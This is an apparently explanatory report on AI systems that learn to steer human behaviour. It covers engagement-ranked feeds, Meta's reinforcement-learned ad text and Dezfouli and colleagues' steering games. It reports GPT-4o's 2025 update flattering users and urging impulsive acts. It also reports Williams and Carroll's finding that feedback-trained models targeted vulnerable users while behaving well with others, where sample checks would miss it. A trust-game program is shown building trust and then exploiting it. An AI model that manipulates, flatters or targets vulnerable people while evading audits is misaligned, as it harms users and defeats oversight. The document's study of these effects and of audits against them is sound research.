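# AI systems that learn to influence people: benefits, harms and public reaction

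## What does it mean for an AI system to learn to influence people?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from records of people's behavior which words, offers or arrangements of options change what people do. Advertisers use such systems to write advertisements, social media companies use them to decide which posts appear first, and chatbot makers use related methods to produce answers that users like. This influence can help a person keep to a diet or get them to buy something they don't need, and they may not notice it in either case. How strongly people object to the influence is a separate question from how large its effect is.

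Jon Whittle (2021), in *AI can now learn to influence human behaviour*, wrote for general readers about a study in which people played three games against a program that learned to steer their choices. Whittle was director of Data61, the data and digital arm of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. CSIRO's main website carries the article's full text under a different byline, Donnellan (2021).

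Most of the uses Whittle named were meant to benefit the public. Governments could use the research to improve social welfare, and to understand and influence how people take up healthy eating or renewable energy. A system might recognise when a person is vulnerable and steer them away from a poor choice. He also proposed defensive software that alerts people when someone is influencing them online and helps them hide their weaknesses, for example by clicking on a few pages to create a misleading browsing record.

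Whittle was much vaguer about misuse. He wrote that AI can serve good or bad ends, and he called for proper governance, with consent and privacy protection for the data that such systems need. In a CSIRO (2021) news release six days earlier, Amir Dezfouli, the neuroscientist who led the study, had warned that these technologies could be "manipulated for gain". Neither man described who might misuse the technology or who might be harmed, although a tool against what Whittle called "influence attacks" implies both an attacker and a target.

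Whittle also conceded that the findings were "still quite abstract" and came from "limited and unrealistic situations". That was a fair description of the field in 2021, but it no longer is. In 2024 Meta tested an ad-writing model on Facebook that had learned from people's clicks, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that had begun to flatter users, probably partly because it had learned from their ratings.

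### Influence, persuasion, nudges and manipulation

Influence is the broadest of the terms. It covers any change in a person's choices, beliefs or habits that a system's behaviour causes, whether or not anybody intended it. The word is just as broad outside computing. If an office worker wants a salad but buys pizza because the salad queue is long, the queue has influenced his choice, even though nobody planned it.

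Persuasion works through arguments, information or appeals that the person can notice and weigh. A colleague tells the office worker how much salt the pizza contains, he thinks about his blood pressure, and he joins the queue after all.

A nudge changes how options appear without removing any of them or changing their cost much. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler introduced the term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses a standard example, in which a cafeteria manager puts the healthier food at eye level while still selling pizza at the same price.

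Manipulation bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, usually without their knowing. The pizza cook manipulates the office worker if he falsely hints that yesterday's salad made somebody ill.

Researchers agree on clear cases of manipulation, such as lying, but disagree about how to define it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a common distinction, in which manipulation influences someone without their full awareness or understanding, while rational persuasion uses honest arguments, so that the person authentically endorses the new belief. Awareness is an awkward test because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, guilt trips and constant nagging are hard to miss, yet people commonly call both manipulative. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) focuses on whether the influencer deliberately circumvents or degrades the other person's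 capacity to reason. That definition handles guilt trips better, but "deliberately" is hard to apply to a computer program.

It is disputed whether nudges are manipulative. For example, a surgeon can tell a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate. The two statements carry the same information, but some evidence suggests that patients choose the operation more often when they hear the first. Philosophers disagree about whether a surgeon who knows this and picks the wording accordingly has manipulated the patient, and none of their proposed tests for manipulation is generally accepted.

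*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) uses "persuasion" broadly, covering both rational persuasion and manipulation, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* classes manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion. A chatbot described in a headline as "more persuasive than people" may therefore have used honest argument, deception or both. The narrower sense of persuasion, influence that a person can notice and weigh, excludes manipulation.

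### Reward and engagement

A program can learn to influence people without representing any of these distinctions, because its training may give it only a score. The usual method is reinforcement learning, which ACM (2025) defines as learning to behave more successfully given reward, a signal about the quality of an agent's behaviour. ACM is the computing society that gave its Turing Award to Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton for founding the field. Animal trainers have used the same idea for thousands of years. A program's reward is a number, but it works like the biscuit that gets a dog to sit more often.

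The program tries an action, receives a score (the reward), and changes its internal settings so that high-scoring actions become more likely. It can learn from experience how its surroundings work and what earns a reward, without knowing either at the start. Training aims to increase the total reward over time, so the program can learn to take actions that earn nothing now but lead to higher rewards later. When a person is part of the surroundings, an action can lead to those later rewards by changing how the person behaves.

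OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training loop for ChatGPT, which runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of writing to produce text. OpenAI gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them against several reward signals and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. The ratings take into account correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer.

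Social media companies tend to use a different measure, engagement, which is recorded use of a product. According to *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), the feeds on most widely used platforms optimise for some combination of likes, shares, comments, views and dwell time (how long a person lingers on a post). *Bonsai* (2025) explains that platforms usually train a model to estimate how likely a user is to click on, watch or comment on a post, then rank posts mainly by those estimates. The trade site PPC Land found 15 such predictions in the code that X, formerly Twitter, has published, for actions ranging from replying to a post to blocking its author. The system combines these predictions into a weighted score.

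A feed of this sort can rely on prediction alone, without the trial and error of reinforcement learning, and still change people's habits. *Bonsai* cites experiments from 2020 in which Meta gave users semi-chronological feeds, and time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Those figures roughly measure how much ranking can affect the time people spend on a platform. They do not show whether users were better off spending more time there, though *Bonsai* reports that maximising engagement often conflicts with users' stated goals.

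### Influence as the aim, as a means and as a by-product

A person might download a health-coaching app in order to walk more. Its makers could score the app on the user's daily steps, and it would learn which reminders, at which hour, tend to produce a walk. The app is meant to change the user's behaviour, and the user has asked for the change. A program that writes advertisements has much the same design, but the advertiser, not the person who sees the advertisement, has asked for the change.

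In other systems, influence is only a means to another goal. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained a program to play a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and try to deliver as many dishes as they can. The program is rewarded for soup, but because people play imperfectly, it can score higher by changing what its partner does. It might set a plate on the counter beside a partner who is better placed to serve, because people tend to pick up a plate within reach. It might also block the partner's way to the onions until the partner fetches only tomatoes, even after the way is clear.

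This is often the most innocent kind of influence, because the two cooks seem to want the same thing. But in one task, Hong and colleagues doubled the reward for soup made only of tomatoes. A person who played for the ordinary score, in which all soup counts equally, would do badly under the new one. The program could therefore gain by steering its partner towards a goal the partner did not start with.

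An AI system can also learn to influence people without anyone intending it, as a by-product of maximising its score. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) gives the example of recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts, videos or products to show. Such a system could have an incentive to make its users more predictable, because predictable users are easier to keep engaged. When a system can easily influence people and its score depends on what they do, changing them will often raise the score.

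In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It agreed with users and flattered them at the expense of good advice. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI made this assessment of its own product within days, and did not isolate how much the button feedback contributed. The events before the launch are better established. Some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI went ahead.

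These categories can overlap. A feed that its owner deliberately tunes to lengthen visits is closer to the health coach than to the system that flatters by accident, but someone who sees only the feed may be unable to tell whether the influence is intended.

### What learning adds to advertising

People worried about commercial influence long before computers could learn. In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire". The philosopher Robert Arrington replied in 1982 that advertising very seldom manipulates anyone, and in 1997 Michael Phillips used a large body of evidence to argue that critics vastly overestimate its power. The same dispute applies to AI systems, because the ability to learn does not by itself make a system powerful.

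An AI system that learns to influence people automates the search for what works. Advertisers on Facebook already had a tool for testing several human-written versions of a text against each other. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, turned the results of these tests into training data. They took pairs of advertisements with the same image and target audience but different words, and marked the version with the higher click rate as the preferred one. They trained a scoring model on these pairs and then used reinforcement learning to adjust a language model until it wrote text that scored well, without anyone having to explain why one wording did better than another.

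Meta then ran a ten-week randomised trial in early 2024 with 34,849 advertisers in the United States, comparing the new model with an older one that imitated a curated set of advertisements. Click rates were about 3.1% with the older model and 3.3% with the new one, a difference of two clicks per thousand views, or 6.7% in relative terms. The standard error in the paper is compatible with a true relative gain of anything from under 1% to about 13%. Jiang and colleagues, all current or former Meta employees, note that a click is only a stand-in for a purchase. This early version of the method learned in a single round from past data, with no further training on how its own advertisements performed. The gain was modest, but the researchers observe that even small improvements are hard to achieve on the platform.

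The scoring model in that trial rated each text by the combined response of everyone who saw it, so the experiment provides no evidence about tailoring to the individual. X's feed, however, already bases its predictions on each user's own history. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports a more troubling result from training language models on the approval of simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were vulnerable to manipulative tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with the rest. Vulnerable people may be harder to identify in real life, but if models do learn to target them, checks on a sample of ordinary conversations could easily miss it.

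A commentary from Toronto Metropolitan University (2026) illustrates such tailoring with an imagined nurse who has told her employer's chatbot about her poor sleep, her burnout and the cost of her divorce. Her hospital is short of staff and offers extra shifts at a reduced rate, and she asks the chatbot whether to take them. A good friend who knew these things could give her excellent advice, but the chatbot could use them to find the argument she is least able to resist. She has no obvious way to tell whose interests the chatbot serves.

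Salespeople have always adjusted to their customers, but they do it one customer at a time. OpenAI finished rolling out its flattering update in two days, and reversing it took about 24 hours once the full rollback began. The method is also easy to adapt to different purposes. Jiang and colleagues suggest that organisations could apply their method wherever they can measure a result, including in public messages about vaccination and energy consumption, which is close to what Whittle had hoped for in 2021.

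## How can a system learn to steer a person's choices?

The three games that Whittle described come from Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. The researchers first trained a neural network on records of how people play a game, until it could predict their next choice. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second program to control that network. Finally, they had the second program play with new people. They call the second program an "adversary", but this report calls it the "steering program" because its goal is sometimes a fair outcome.

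### A stand-in for the person

A steering program could learn by trial and error on real people, but it would need far more trials than people have time for. For the first game alone, the researchers tried 18 combinations of settings and trained the program for up to 900,000 steps with each. They therefore built a learner model, a neural network that predicts a person's next choice, and trained the program on it instead of on people.

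On each turn of a game, the learner model takes in the person's last choice, the reward that followed and what the screen now shows. It uses these to update its internal state, a short list of numbers that summarizes the game so far. From this state it calculates a probability for each choice the person could make next.

To train the model, the researchers compare its probabilities with what people really did, and adjust it to make this total as small as possible:

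L(Θ) = −Σₙ Σₜ log πₙ,ₜ(aₙ,ₜ)

Here aₙ,ₜ is the choice person n made on turn t, π is the probability the model gave to that choice, and Θ stands for the network's adjustable settings. The logarithm penalises confident mistakes heavily. A model that gave an 80% chance to the choice the person made adds 0.22 to the total, while one that gave it 10% adds 2.30.

This procedure needs no theory of how people decide, which can be a strength. An earlier study, *Models that learn how humans learn* (Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues, 2019), had 101 people press one of two buttons to win chocolates or crackers. About two thirds of them had depression or bipolar disorder. A standard psychological model called Q-learning estimates the reward from each button and favours the higher one, so a win always makes it more likely to press the same button again. The healthy and the depressed participants instead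 tended to switch after a win, and no setting of the standard model could reproduce that habit. The neural network learned it from the data, and it predicted the choices of people whose data it had not been trained on better than any of the simpler models did. A steering program that trains on such a network can therefore exploit habits that no psychologist has described.

### Practice on the stand-in

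Once the learner model predicted people well enough, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan stopped training it and used it to train the steering program. On each turn, the program reads the model's internal state and selects which rewards to offer or what to show next. The model then makes a choice, and the program receives a score. In the first game, for example, the program scored whenever the model picked the option the researchers wanted people to pick.

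When a real person plays, the learner model keeps running but no longer makes the choices. It updates its state based on the person's choices, and the steering program uses that state to decide what to do next. Two people who play differently will therefore get different treatment from the same program, without retraining.

The method needs only records of people playing normally, so researchers don't have to steer anyone while collecting data. Dezfouli and colleagues point out that suitable records already exist in some settings. Other researchers leave out the learner model and learn a strategy directly from the records, as Hong and colleagues did for their kitchen game. But a learner model lets researchers run the finished program against it as often as they like and study the program's tactics.

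### Rewards that nobody finds

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) introduced the first game to launch a competition in influencing people. A player chooses between two options 100 times, learning after each choice whether it earned a reward but never whether the other option would have earned one. The game's designer must assign exactly 25 rewards to each option, but tries to make players prefer one of them, the target.

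In Dezfouli and colleagues' version, people chose between two squares on a screen. A smiley face meant they earned one cent, and a sad face meant they earned nothing. They were also paid a fixed fee of 40 cents. The researchers trained the learner model on 484 people who had played without a steering program, then tested the steering program on 157 others. They picked the target 70% of the time on average. The researchers did not run a separate control group, but compared this result with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards.

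The program could do this because the rule counts rewards when the program places them, whether or not the player finds them. Before each turn, the program decides which of the two squares will hold a reward. Suppose the learner model gives a 90% chance that the player will pick the target. Placing a reward on the other square then uses up one of that square's 25, but the player has only a 10% chance of finding it. Dezfouli and colleagues call this "burning" the reward. If the program could place all 25 on turns like this, the player would find only two or three of them.

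The program does the opposite with the target's rewards, placing them when the player is likely to choose the target. The researchers examined its tactics in simulated games against the learner model. In one game, it began with an unbroken run of rewards on the target. It then placed them less often, which saved some for later and hardly changed the simulated player's preference. Whenever the player tried the other square, the program briefly rewarded the target more often until the player came back.

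Another simulated player tended to alternate. If it tried the other square and got no reward, it usually went back to the target on the next turn. The program learned to put a reward on the other square on that turn, just after the player had left it.

Every choice gave the outcome the program had assigned to it beforehand, so the program never misreported a result. The player saw a biased sample of an evenly balanced game and drew a reasonable conclusion from it.

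These tactics depend on having the right model of the player. The steering program got its own learner model to choose the target 76.4% of the time, somewhat more often than it did with people. The figure fell to 55.2% when the researchers ran the program against a Q-learning player, which learns from rewards in a different way. Dan and Loewenstein had found a similar effect in simulations. A program that adapted to a Q-learning player reached 70% if it had trained on that kind of player, but only 52% if it had trained on another kind. A simple rule that put all the target's rewards at the start and all the other option's rewards at the end reached 55%, which was better than the adaptive program trained on the wrong kind of player.

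### A rule written by hand

This game does not require machine learning. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, describe the algorithm that did best in Dan and Loewenstein's competition. Two of them wrote it by hand, on the hunch that people like to find a pattern. The algorithm first rewards every second choice of the target, then every third, every fourth and every fifth. If the player tries the other option, the pattern stops, and it resumes only when the player commits to the target again.

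The idea for the algorithm RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick") came from watching colleagues play earlier versions. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the designers, reports that these colleagues kept saying they had figured out the logic. RaCaS also hides the other option's rewards in much the same way as the learned program. It places them when the player seems committed to the target and leaves any remainder for the final turns.

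Players chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost the same as the learned program's 70%. The two results come from separate groups of online workers, so the comparison is rough. The same designers also entered fixed schedules, which give every player the same sequence of rewards, and the best of these reached about 64%. Adapting to the individual therefore seems to have helped, but a fixed sequence achieved most of the increase from 50% to 70%.

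So the learned program was probably no better at this game than a strategy based on a good idea about human psychology. Its advantage is that nobody had to come up with such an idea first. Dezfouli and colleagues could apply the same procedure to two quite different games, where a rule about patterns of rewards would have been of little use.

The competition also gives some idea of how much money the steering cost people. Players who faced the handwritten algorithm collected about 25 rewards each, roughly what they would have got by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly between the options averaged 28 rewards and the rest averaged 24.6, a difference of about three cents at a cent per reward. This is only a correlation, since the players decided for themselves how much to explore.

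### Mistakes at the right moment

In the second game, the steering program could only choose the order of the shapes and had no rewards to hand out. People saw 350 shapes, one after another. They had to press the space bar for nine in ten of them, such as an orange circle, and hold back for the rest, such as a blue triangle. Psychologists use this "go/no-go" task to study how well people stop themselves from acting on a habit.

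Normally the no-go shapes come at random. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the learner model on data from 770 people who had played that way, then let the steering program rearrange the shapes to cause as many mistakes as possible without changing the number of each. The researchers tested the program's order on 139 people, who made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 for people given the random order.

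Unlike the program in the first game, this one did not adapt to the player. It received only how far the game had gone and how many shapes of each kind it had used, not the player's responses. It had learned that people in general fail to hold back more often as the game goes on. It moved no-go shapes towards the end but did not put them all there, probably because people who see many no-go shapes in a row become alert again.

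The 23% increase amounts to only about two extra mistakes in 350 turns. Dezfouli and colleagues argue that any significant change is an achievement in such a restricted task, which is reasonable because the program could change only the order. In both conditions, they also excluded anyone who made 32 or more mistakes. That removes people who weren't paying attention, but it would also remove anyone the program had caused to make that many mistakes, so the true effect might be somewhat larger.

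### Winning trust and using it

In the third game, a person acts as an investor and the steering program acts as a trustee, who looks after the investor's money. In each of ten rounds, the investor receives 20 units, worth a cent each, and can send any number of them to the trustee. The researchers triple whatever the investor sends, and the trustee then decides how much of the tripled sum to return.

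Suppose the investor sends 10 units. These become 30, and the investor still has the other 10. If the trustee returns a third of the 30, both players end the round with 20. If it returns nothing, the investor has 10 and the trustee has 30. The program could not return exactly a third, however, because it had only five repayments to choose from:

| Share returned | Investor ends with | Trustee ends with |
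|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 30 |
| 25% | 17.5 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 15 |
| 75% | 32.5 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 40 | 0 |

It could return only a third on average. For instance, if it returned 25% in two rounds and 50% in another, each player would have 60 units after the three rounds.

More generally, if the investor sends x units, the two players end the round with a total of 20 + 2x, so an equal split gives each of them 10 + x. To achieve this, the trustee must return 2x − 10 units. An equal split is impossible if x is less than 5, because the investor is ahead even when the trustee returns nothing.

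Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan trained the learner model on data from 232 people whose trustee repaid them at random (*Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*). These people generally invested more after getting back a larger share in the previous round. The researchers then trained two steering programs on the same learner model, using a different score for each.

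One program was scored in each round on its profit, which was three times the investment minus the repayment. A generous repayment reduced its profit in that round but encouraged a larger investment in the next. The program learned to repay generously at first and then cut its repayments sharply. If an investor sent very little in the early rounds, the program might return as much as 75% to encourage them. It returned nothing in the last round because there were no later investments to encourage.

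The other program was trained to be fair. It was scored only after the last round, when it lost a point for every unit of difference between the two players' total earnings. It also repaid generously at the start if the investor sent little, but later it repaid in proportion to the investment. When an investor sent about 10 units, it returned around 30% of the tripled sum, close to the third that gives an equal split.

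Both programs did what the researchers had trained them to do. The profit-seeking program, which played with 209 people, earned significantly more than either a random trustee or the fair program. The fair program, which played with 155 people, left a smaller gap between the players' earnings than either of the others. According to proto.life's *Artificial Intelligence Is Learning to Manipulate You* (2021), the profit-seeking program earned about 270 units. It could have earned more by being fair to an investor who trusted it completely. If the investor sent all 20 units every round and got back half of the tripled sum, each player would earn 300 units over the game. It is unclear whether any strategy could persuade people to invest that much from the first round.

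CSIRO announced that the method can "build trust". Both programs did, but the profit-seeking one then exploited that trust. In the first few rounds, an investor might have found it hard to tell which program they were playing with.

A fair result can still leave the investor worse off. An investor who sends 5 units and gets nothing back ends the round with 15, the same as the trustee, but would have had 20 by sending nothing. If both players end with the same amount, the investor gains only by sending more than 10. The fair program did encourage larger investments, but its score measured only the gap between the players' earnings, not whether the investor came out ahead. Anyone who wants to use this method to help people has to decide what counts as help and build that into the score.

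### How far the results reach

Dezfouli told CSIRO that the research was "theoretical" but that its implications were "potentially quite staggering". The experiments support the first claim better than the second. All the participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. They had only pennies at stake in the choice task, and in the trust game an investor who sent nothing would have earned two dollars plus the 40-cent fee. Few people would think hard about such small sums, and they might be more careful with their savings or health. The paper also gives no evidence that any preference lasted after the game ended.

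The games are also unusually well suited to steering. In the choice task, a person picks between two options 100 times and gets immediate feedback each time, all of it controlled by the program. Someone choosing a pension has thousands of options, makes the choice perhaps once in ten years, and can ask a friend. Other things in a person's life would interfere with most attempts to steer them, but they hardly affect someone clicking on squares for a few minutes.

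Research on nudges suggests that an intervention that works well in a controlled game may do little in ordinary life. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report a large effect for their algorithm, 1.16 on a standard scale that divides the size of a change by how much individuals vary. They also cite a review of nudge experiments in which the average effect was only 0.04 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish successes. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a nudge is often a single change, while the algorithm adjusts its rewards 100 times.

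Shani-Narkiss and colleagues suggest that their result might be a lower bound, because they chose several details of the algorithm arbitrarily and a better version could have a stronger effect. That is plausible for the same game, but it gives little reason to expect an equally strong effect on decisions that matter more to people.

The method also faces a technical obstacle, because the learner model is trained only on normal play, while the steering program tries to bring about situations that normal play rarely produces. The model's predictions may be poor in those situations, and the program can then learn tricks that work on the model but fail on people. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small, with three to ten memory cells, partly to avoid this. They think this problem may help explain why researchers sometimes won't get the behaviour they want at the first attempt. They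 propose testing the program on people, retraining the learner model on the results and repeating the process. They conjecture that this would often work, but did not try it in these experiments.

A company with millions of users would find that remedy much easier than a university does. It already has records of normal behaviour, it can test a new version every day, and its users return for months. The study's short sessions and small samples are therefore a poor guide to what such a company could achieve. Simulated users are also no longer limited to games with two buttons, as Williams and Carroll's experiments with chatbots show. Although the study is good evidence that the method works, it is only weak evidence of how much the method could change behaviour outside a game.

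### Who is susceptible, and could an audit detect steering?

An average of 70% can hide large differences between people. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues return to the choice task and the go/no-go task to find out who is susceptible. Their learner model is a much smaller neural network, with only four units, so that they can map how its preferences change. On this map they look for fixed points, the levels at which a preference would settle if the same thing kept happening. One of these is the preference a person would end up with for an option if they kept choosing it and getting nothing.

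In normal play, this fixed point was −0.24, a slight preference against the option. With a steering program, it was +1.11. If these numbers are log-odds, as the abstract's units suggest, a person would choose the unrewarding option about 44% of the time in normal play and about 75% of the time after steering. George and colleagues conclude that steering reshapes the whole pattern of how people decide, rather than working turn by turn. But people may have been learning just as they always do. The steered players saw unusual sequences of rewards, and a network that learns from unusual data may end up with a different map for that reason alone.

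They also report that a person's fixed point before steering predicts their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60. About 36% of people resisted, and they started out nearly indifferent between the options. This correlation is substantial but leaves nearly two thirds of the variation in susceptibility unexplained. Some of the correlation could also be an artefact. If susceptibility means how far a person's fixed point rose, a starting measurement that was too low by chance would make the rise look larger. The abstract does not define susceptibility, so it is hard to know how much this matters.

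If the finding holds, a regulator could use the test to identify people who need protection before anyone has tried to steer them, but a company could also use it to pick out the easiest targets.

George and colleagues propose using their method as an audit. An auditor would fit the small network to each user's recorded behaviour, calculate the fixed point for unrewarded choices, and flag users whose fixed point had drifted outside the normal range. They call this the first deployable way to detect such steering. In the abstract, they report results only from the two laboratory tasks and no trial on a real product. The abstract is on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, but it is unclear from the listing whether the paper belongs to the main conference or a workshop.

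An audit of a real product would be considerably harder. The auditor would first have to decide what counts as an option and what counts as a reward, because a social media feed has no equivalent of two squares that either give a reward or don't. People's habits also change when they move house or lose interest in a hobby, and the auditor would have to tell such changes apart from steering. To know how habits normally vary, the auditor would need records from people whom nobody had tried to steer, and a platform that ranks everything its users see may not have any.

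## What can groups gain?

Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a rabbit alone. Both would rather share the stag, but a hunter who waits for it while the other chases rabbits goes home with nothing. Each may therefore settle for a rabbit, although neither gains from the other's loss. Economists call this game the stag hunt. In *Coordination on Networks*, Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013) had people play it with their neighbours on a network. In simulations, cliquish networks reached the better outcome more often than random ones, but with real people they did not.

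Groups can also fail because nobody sees the whole problem. *Does communication help people coordinate?* describes a task in which 20 people had to agree on one choice while seeing only what their neighbours chose. Agreement became more likely when messages reached everybody, but not when they passed only between neighbours. A large group may have no way to message everybody, and a well-placed agent that changes what the people around it do might help instead.

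### A little randomness in the right place

In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) tested this idea with a colouring puzzle. Each network had 20 positions. Players chose green, orange or purple, could change at any time, and saw only their neighbours' colours. The group succeeded when no two neighbours matched. Every puzzle had a solution, and everyone earned a larger bonus the faster the group found it, with no bonus after five minutes.

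These players had no reason to compete, yet groups made up only of people solved 20 of 30 puzzles. Suppose Ann and Ben are neighbours and both are green. Each also has one orange neighbour and one purple neighbour, so whatever colour they pick, they will match somebody. If Ann's orange neighbour, Carla, turned purple, Ann could turn orange without matching anyone. But Carla has no reason to change because she doesn't match any of her own neighbours, so the group stays stuck until somebody makes a choice that looks like a mistake.

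The researchers replaced three of the 20 people with bots, simple programs that did not learn. Every 1.5 seconds, a bot switched to the colour least common among its neighbours, except that some bots picked a colour at random 10% or 30% of the time. The researchers also varied where the bots sat. In all, 4,000 people took part in 230 groups. The study's supplement, *Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents Improve Global Human Coordination in Network Experiments SI*, gives the share of puzzles that each kind of group solved:

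| Position of the bots | No random choices | 10% random | 30% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most neighbours | 60% | 85% | 50% |
| Fewest neighbours | 50% | 65% | 70% |
| Random position | 45% | 55% | 50% |

Groups without bots solved 67% of the puzzles. Only one of the nine combinations of bot behaviour and position did significantly better, the one with slightly random bots in the best-connected positions. It cut the median time from 232.4 seconds to 103.1. With nine comparisons, one might look good by luck, and the p-value of 0.015 would not be significant after a strict correction for this. An analysis that allowed for the difficulty of each puzzle gave 0.005, which would be just significant after the correction. The benefit is therefore plausible, but the evidence comes from 20 groups, and most of the other bots did not help.

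The successful bots also changed how people played with each other. Well-connected people began to make more unexpected choices, while people at the edges made fewer. The group spent less time stuck, even on links between two people who had no bot beside them. The more randomly the bots behaved, the less satisfied their neighbours were with their fellow players. But these neighbours shared in the bonus, so they probably benefited overall too.

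### A tactic nobody had shown

Shirado and Christakis had to guess in advance that randomness would help. In Hong and colleagues' kitchen game, the program had to learn how to help using only recordings of people playing with each other. For the first experiment, the researchers recorded 20 ordinary games and five more in which one player also earned a small reward for moving ingredients onto counters, without the other player's knowledge.

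In some recordings, a player picked up a plate by mistake and put it down on a counter. In others, a player noticed a plate nearby and used it. The program combined these fragments into the tactic of passing a plate to get a partner to serve the soup, which none of the recordings showed. Hong and colleagues call this way of combining fragments "stitching".

It could do so because of the way it calculates the value of an action:

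Q(s, a) = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the program's estimate of the total reward after taking action a in situation s. It equals the immediate reward r plus the highest estimated value of any action a′ in the next situation s′. The factor γ, here 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less.

Suppose one recording shows a player finding a plate nearby and delivering a soup worth 10 points 20 steps later. Having a plate beside that player is then worth about 8.2 points (10 × 0.99²⁰). In another recording, somebody puts a plate down near a partner, but no soup is delivered. The program still estimates that action's value at about 8.1 points, because it leads to the same situation that preceded the delivery in the first recording. The method also lowers the estimates for actions that the recorded players did not take, which makes the program less likely to rely on tricks it has no evidence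 for.

The researchers could set a new task without recording new games, by recalculating the rewards in the old ones. In one task, a soup was worth double if the human partner delivered it. Ten people played with the program and its rivals, for 30 games per method in each kitchen. The program scored higher than one that imitated all the recorded players, one that imitated only their ten best games, and one that had practised against copies of itself in a simulator. In one game, it left a plate near its partner and went to fetch more ingredients, and the partner dropped an onion to serve the soup.

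When blocking the way to the onions, the program also has to recognize when its partner has switched to tomatoes, because it should then stop. Hong and colleagues therefore trained a second network to estimate the partner's hidden strategy. This network condensed the last four moments of play into eight numbers and was trained to make those numbers useful for predicting the partner's next move. The main program used them to decide whether to keep blocking. This program did better than a version that received the same recent history but had no separate training in estimating the partner's strategy.

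A higher score could simply mean that the program was better at cooking. To check this, Hong and colleagues paired all the programs with a scripted partner that always fetched onions, no matter what the other player did. The programs then scored about the same, which is good evidence that the advantage with people came from changing what those people did. The researchers also point out that scores rose between the first and last 100 steps of a game, but this is weaker evidence because the first soup takes time to make. Ten people playing one simple video game are also a small sample for drawing conclusions about human partners in general.

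Hong and colleagues warn that the same skill does harm if the program misjudges what people value, because it will steer them towards performance that meets its goal but is worse for them. They give the example of social media recommendations that waste people's time. They suggest making such programs suitably uncertain about what people want.

### Deciding who meets whom

In the colouring puzzle and the kitchen, no player succeeded at another's expense. Many groups have the harder problem that each member does best by letting the others do the work. *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem in groups of 16 people on a network. In each of 15 rounds, a player either cooperated or defected. Cooperating cost the player 0.05 per neighbour and gave each neighbour 0.10. If everyone had four neighbours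 and cooperated, each player would gain 0.20 a round, but a lone defector would gain 0.40.

In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) had already used handwritten bots to rearrange the links between players in a similar game. With 1,024 people in 64 networks, cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4%. McKee and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train a planner, a neural network that recommends which links to make or break. They trained it on simulated players fitted to records of real people.

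Cooperation started at about 69.5% in all conditions. By the last round it had fallen to 42.8% in groups whose network never changed and to 57.0% in groups given random recommendations. It rose to 77.7% with the learned planner. With a rule modelled on Shirado and Christakis's approach, which separated defectors from cooperators, it ended at 61.2%. That approach had worked much better in their own study, so the size of these gains seems to depend heavily on the details of the experiment.

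The learned planner almost always recommended linking two cooperators and breaking links between two defectors. Surprisingly, it often connected defectors to cooperators early in the game, and recommended removing more of those links only later. A typical defector ended up with a few neighbours, nearly all of them cooperators.

McKee and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that copied this pattern. In the first round, it recommended breaking a link between a cooperator and a defector 4.8% of the time, and by the last round 72.2%. The rule raised cooperation about as much as the neural network did. Cooperation collapsed under a planner that simply connected people as densely as possible. The neural network's main contribution was therefore an idea that nobody had tried, which people could use without the network once they understood it.

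The group had more money under the learned planner and shared it fairly evenly. But defectors never earned less on average than cooperators, so the people who contributed were subsidising those who did not. Whether that is fair depends on how one weighs the burden on cooperators against the alternative, in which cooperation declines and there is less to share.

### Keeping a common resource alive

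A planner can also control the resource. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), four players shared a pool of 200 units. In each round, the planner handed out units from the pool, and each player decided how many to keep and returned the rest. Returned units grew by 40%, but the pool could never exceed 200, and the game ended if it ran out.

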